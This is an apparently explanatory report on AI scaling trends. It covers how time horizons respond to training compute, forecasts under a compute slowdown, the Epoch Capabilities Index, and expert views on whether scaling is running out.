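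The elasticity was about 0.45. With the same recipe, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises by 3.69 for each unit of capability. As a rough check, multiplying this by their Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12 gives 0.44. Their average slope gives 0.62, so the match is close partly because both estimates use the same model family.

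With an elasticity below one, the average return on training compute falls as a developer scales up a fixed recipe. But Whitfill and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's total research compute grew at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizon from 2018 to 2025. The time horizon per FLOP of research compute therefore stayed roughly constant, with better recipes making up for the diminishing return on each one.

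The framework also gives an efficiency gain of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2- to 37-fold. The calculation divides the growth rate of the horizon by the elasticity and subtracts the growth rate of training compute. A seven-month doubling time and 4-fold yearly growth in compute give about 3.4-fold, close to the published figure. But METR's data also suggest that the doubling time fell to about four months in 2024, which raises the result to 24-fold if the other inputs stay the same. Recipes probably did not become that much better at using training compute. Longer reasoning at test time also lengthens the horizon, and the calculation counts all of that increase as efficiency.

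### What a compute slowdown would do to the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep rising at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Models reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 percent success, they reach it seven years later than on the old trend.

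Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time went from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings away would arrive 14 months late, and one eight doublings away would arrive 56 months late. At any date, the horizon at 80 percent success is shorter than the one at 50 percent, so it needs more doublings to reach the same length.

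The forecast depends mainly on the assumption that experimental compute is the bottleneck in research. If AI systems could improve recipes quickly without more compute, a scenario known as a software-only singularity, horizon growth would no longer track compute growth. Adding human researchers to the model changes the forecast less, since halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

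The delays are longer if the elasticity falls as compute rises. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allowed this, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. That curve also fitted the two model families slightly better, explaining 97 percent of the variation.

The faster growth since 2024 is harder to explain with the model. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, the growth of research compute should have sped up by a similar factor, unless something outside the model contributed. Longer reasoning is an obvious possibility. Newer data may not settle this soon, because METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the best AI models had already reached that level.

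### Progress at the frontier since 2024

Epoch AI applies Ho and colleagues' method to continuously updated data and publishes the result, in different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since September 2024, it has risen about 14 points a year.

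Progress seems to have accelerated in 2024. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, the best-fitting line bends in April 2024, after which capability rises 1.95 times as fast. They treat this result cautiously because it falls just short of their threshold of a twofold change, and because their method detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. Still, extending the earlier trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year. All the models that advanced the frontier in that year were reasoning models.

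GPT-5 was one of the biggest recent steps in capability, yet Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5's capability is 0.56 higher, about a year's worth of progress at the usual rate. With the average slope of 0.168, efficiency would have to rise at least 28-fold to account for this difference in the regression. Some of the difference must come from how long GPT-5 reasons at its highest setting, so the 28-fold figure is better evidence of the regression's limits than of OpenAI's training methods. The comparison also doesn't show how much OpenAI would have gained by training GPT-5 with more compute.

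Outsiders lack the training-compute estimates needed to make even this comparison for the leading closed models of 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that worldwide AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but a company can use new capacity to serve customers or run experiments without making its largest training run bigger.

Any estimate of the return to compute from the index depends on the missing figures. If training compute tripled each year, 14 points a year would be 29 points per tenfold increase in compute, and if it grew 5-fold each year, 20 points. Both numbers also include the gains from better recipes, so the return to compute alone would be lower. If compute didn't grow, all the progress would have come from something other than compute.

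### The case that scaling is running out

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, published *AI Goes Mainstream* in November 2026. As Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but says that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects further progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

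The panel's argument is mainly about the marginal return on money and whether developers can afford the next tenfold increase. It holds even if the curve stays log-linear, because the next step would eventually cost more than anyone would pay. The report adds that AI "is not yet paying its way", which affects how long companies can keep increasing their budgets.

The shortage of data strengthens the argument, because returns shrink faster when a developer enlarges the model without adding text. Reusing text or generating synthetic text might help, but the usual scaling fits assume fresh data, so they may overestimate performance once it runs out.

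*AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's main conclusions. One is that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. Another is that the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and inference compute, so the panel expects developers to change how they use compute more than to stop needing it.

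Sara Hooker, a member of the panel, makes a stronger claim in The Indian Express' *‘Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans’* (2026). She says that developers can no longer gain by scaling up transformers and that "scaling laws are broken now". Her claim is about the return on each tenfold increase in compute, which on her account has fallen to around zero. She thinks progress now depends more on how a model learns and interacts with the world. Hooker has a commercial interest in this alternative to scaling because she leads Adaption Labs, a company that builds systems meant to learn continuously from use.

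GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 fits her view that training methods can matter more than size. It doesn't show that size has stopped mattering, because OpenAI changed the method and the compute together. In the pretraining sweeps, gains shrank as compute grew but did not disappear. Those sweeps used far less compute than a frontier run, so they can't rule out that scaling breaks down at that level, but no public evidence shows that it does. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* also finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

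The same article quotes two prominent doubters with different objections. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, says scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI, which could be true even if benchmark scores kept rising with compute. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". In terms of the regression, he expects future gains to come more from h than from k.

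### The case that progress has continued

The opposing case relies on benchmark results. Stanford HAI found that scores rose across language, reasoning, coding and mathematics in 2025, although it also noted growing doubts about the benchmarks' reliability. The Capabilities Index, which depends less on any single test, shows no slowdown up to September 2026. If recipes account for half or more of the gains, as the estimates from the Llama families suggest, a shortage of compute would slow progress considerably but not end it.

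This case measures performance per year, which does not account for how much compute each model used. Rising scores are therefore good evidence against the claim that AI progress has stopped, but weak evidence about what a larger training run would achieve. Costs may also have risen steeply, which a chart of scores against dates would not show.

Speakers at a San Francisco conference in November 2024 had already drawn this distinction. According to Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said pretraining had hit a wall but AI progress had not. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw no reason to expect any slowdown.

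Later results support both men on overall progress. The best capability that Ho and colleagues measured rose well above its 2024 level within a year, and Epoch AI's index has kept rising since. Wang's claim about pretraining is harder to assess because the models that advanced the frontier combined pretraining with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and their developers have not published results that isolate pretraining's contribution.
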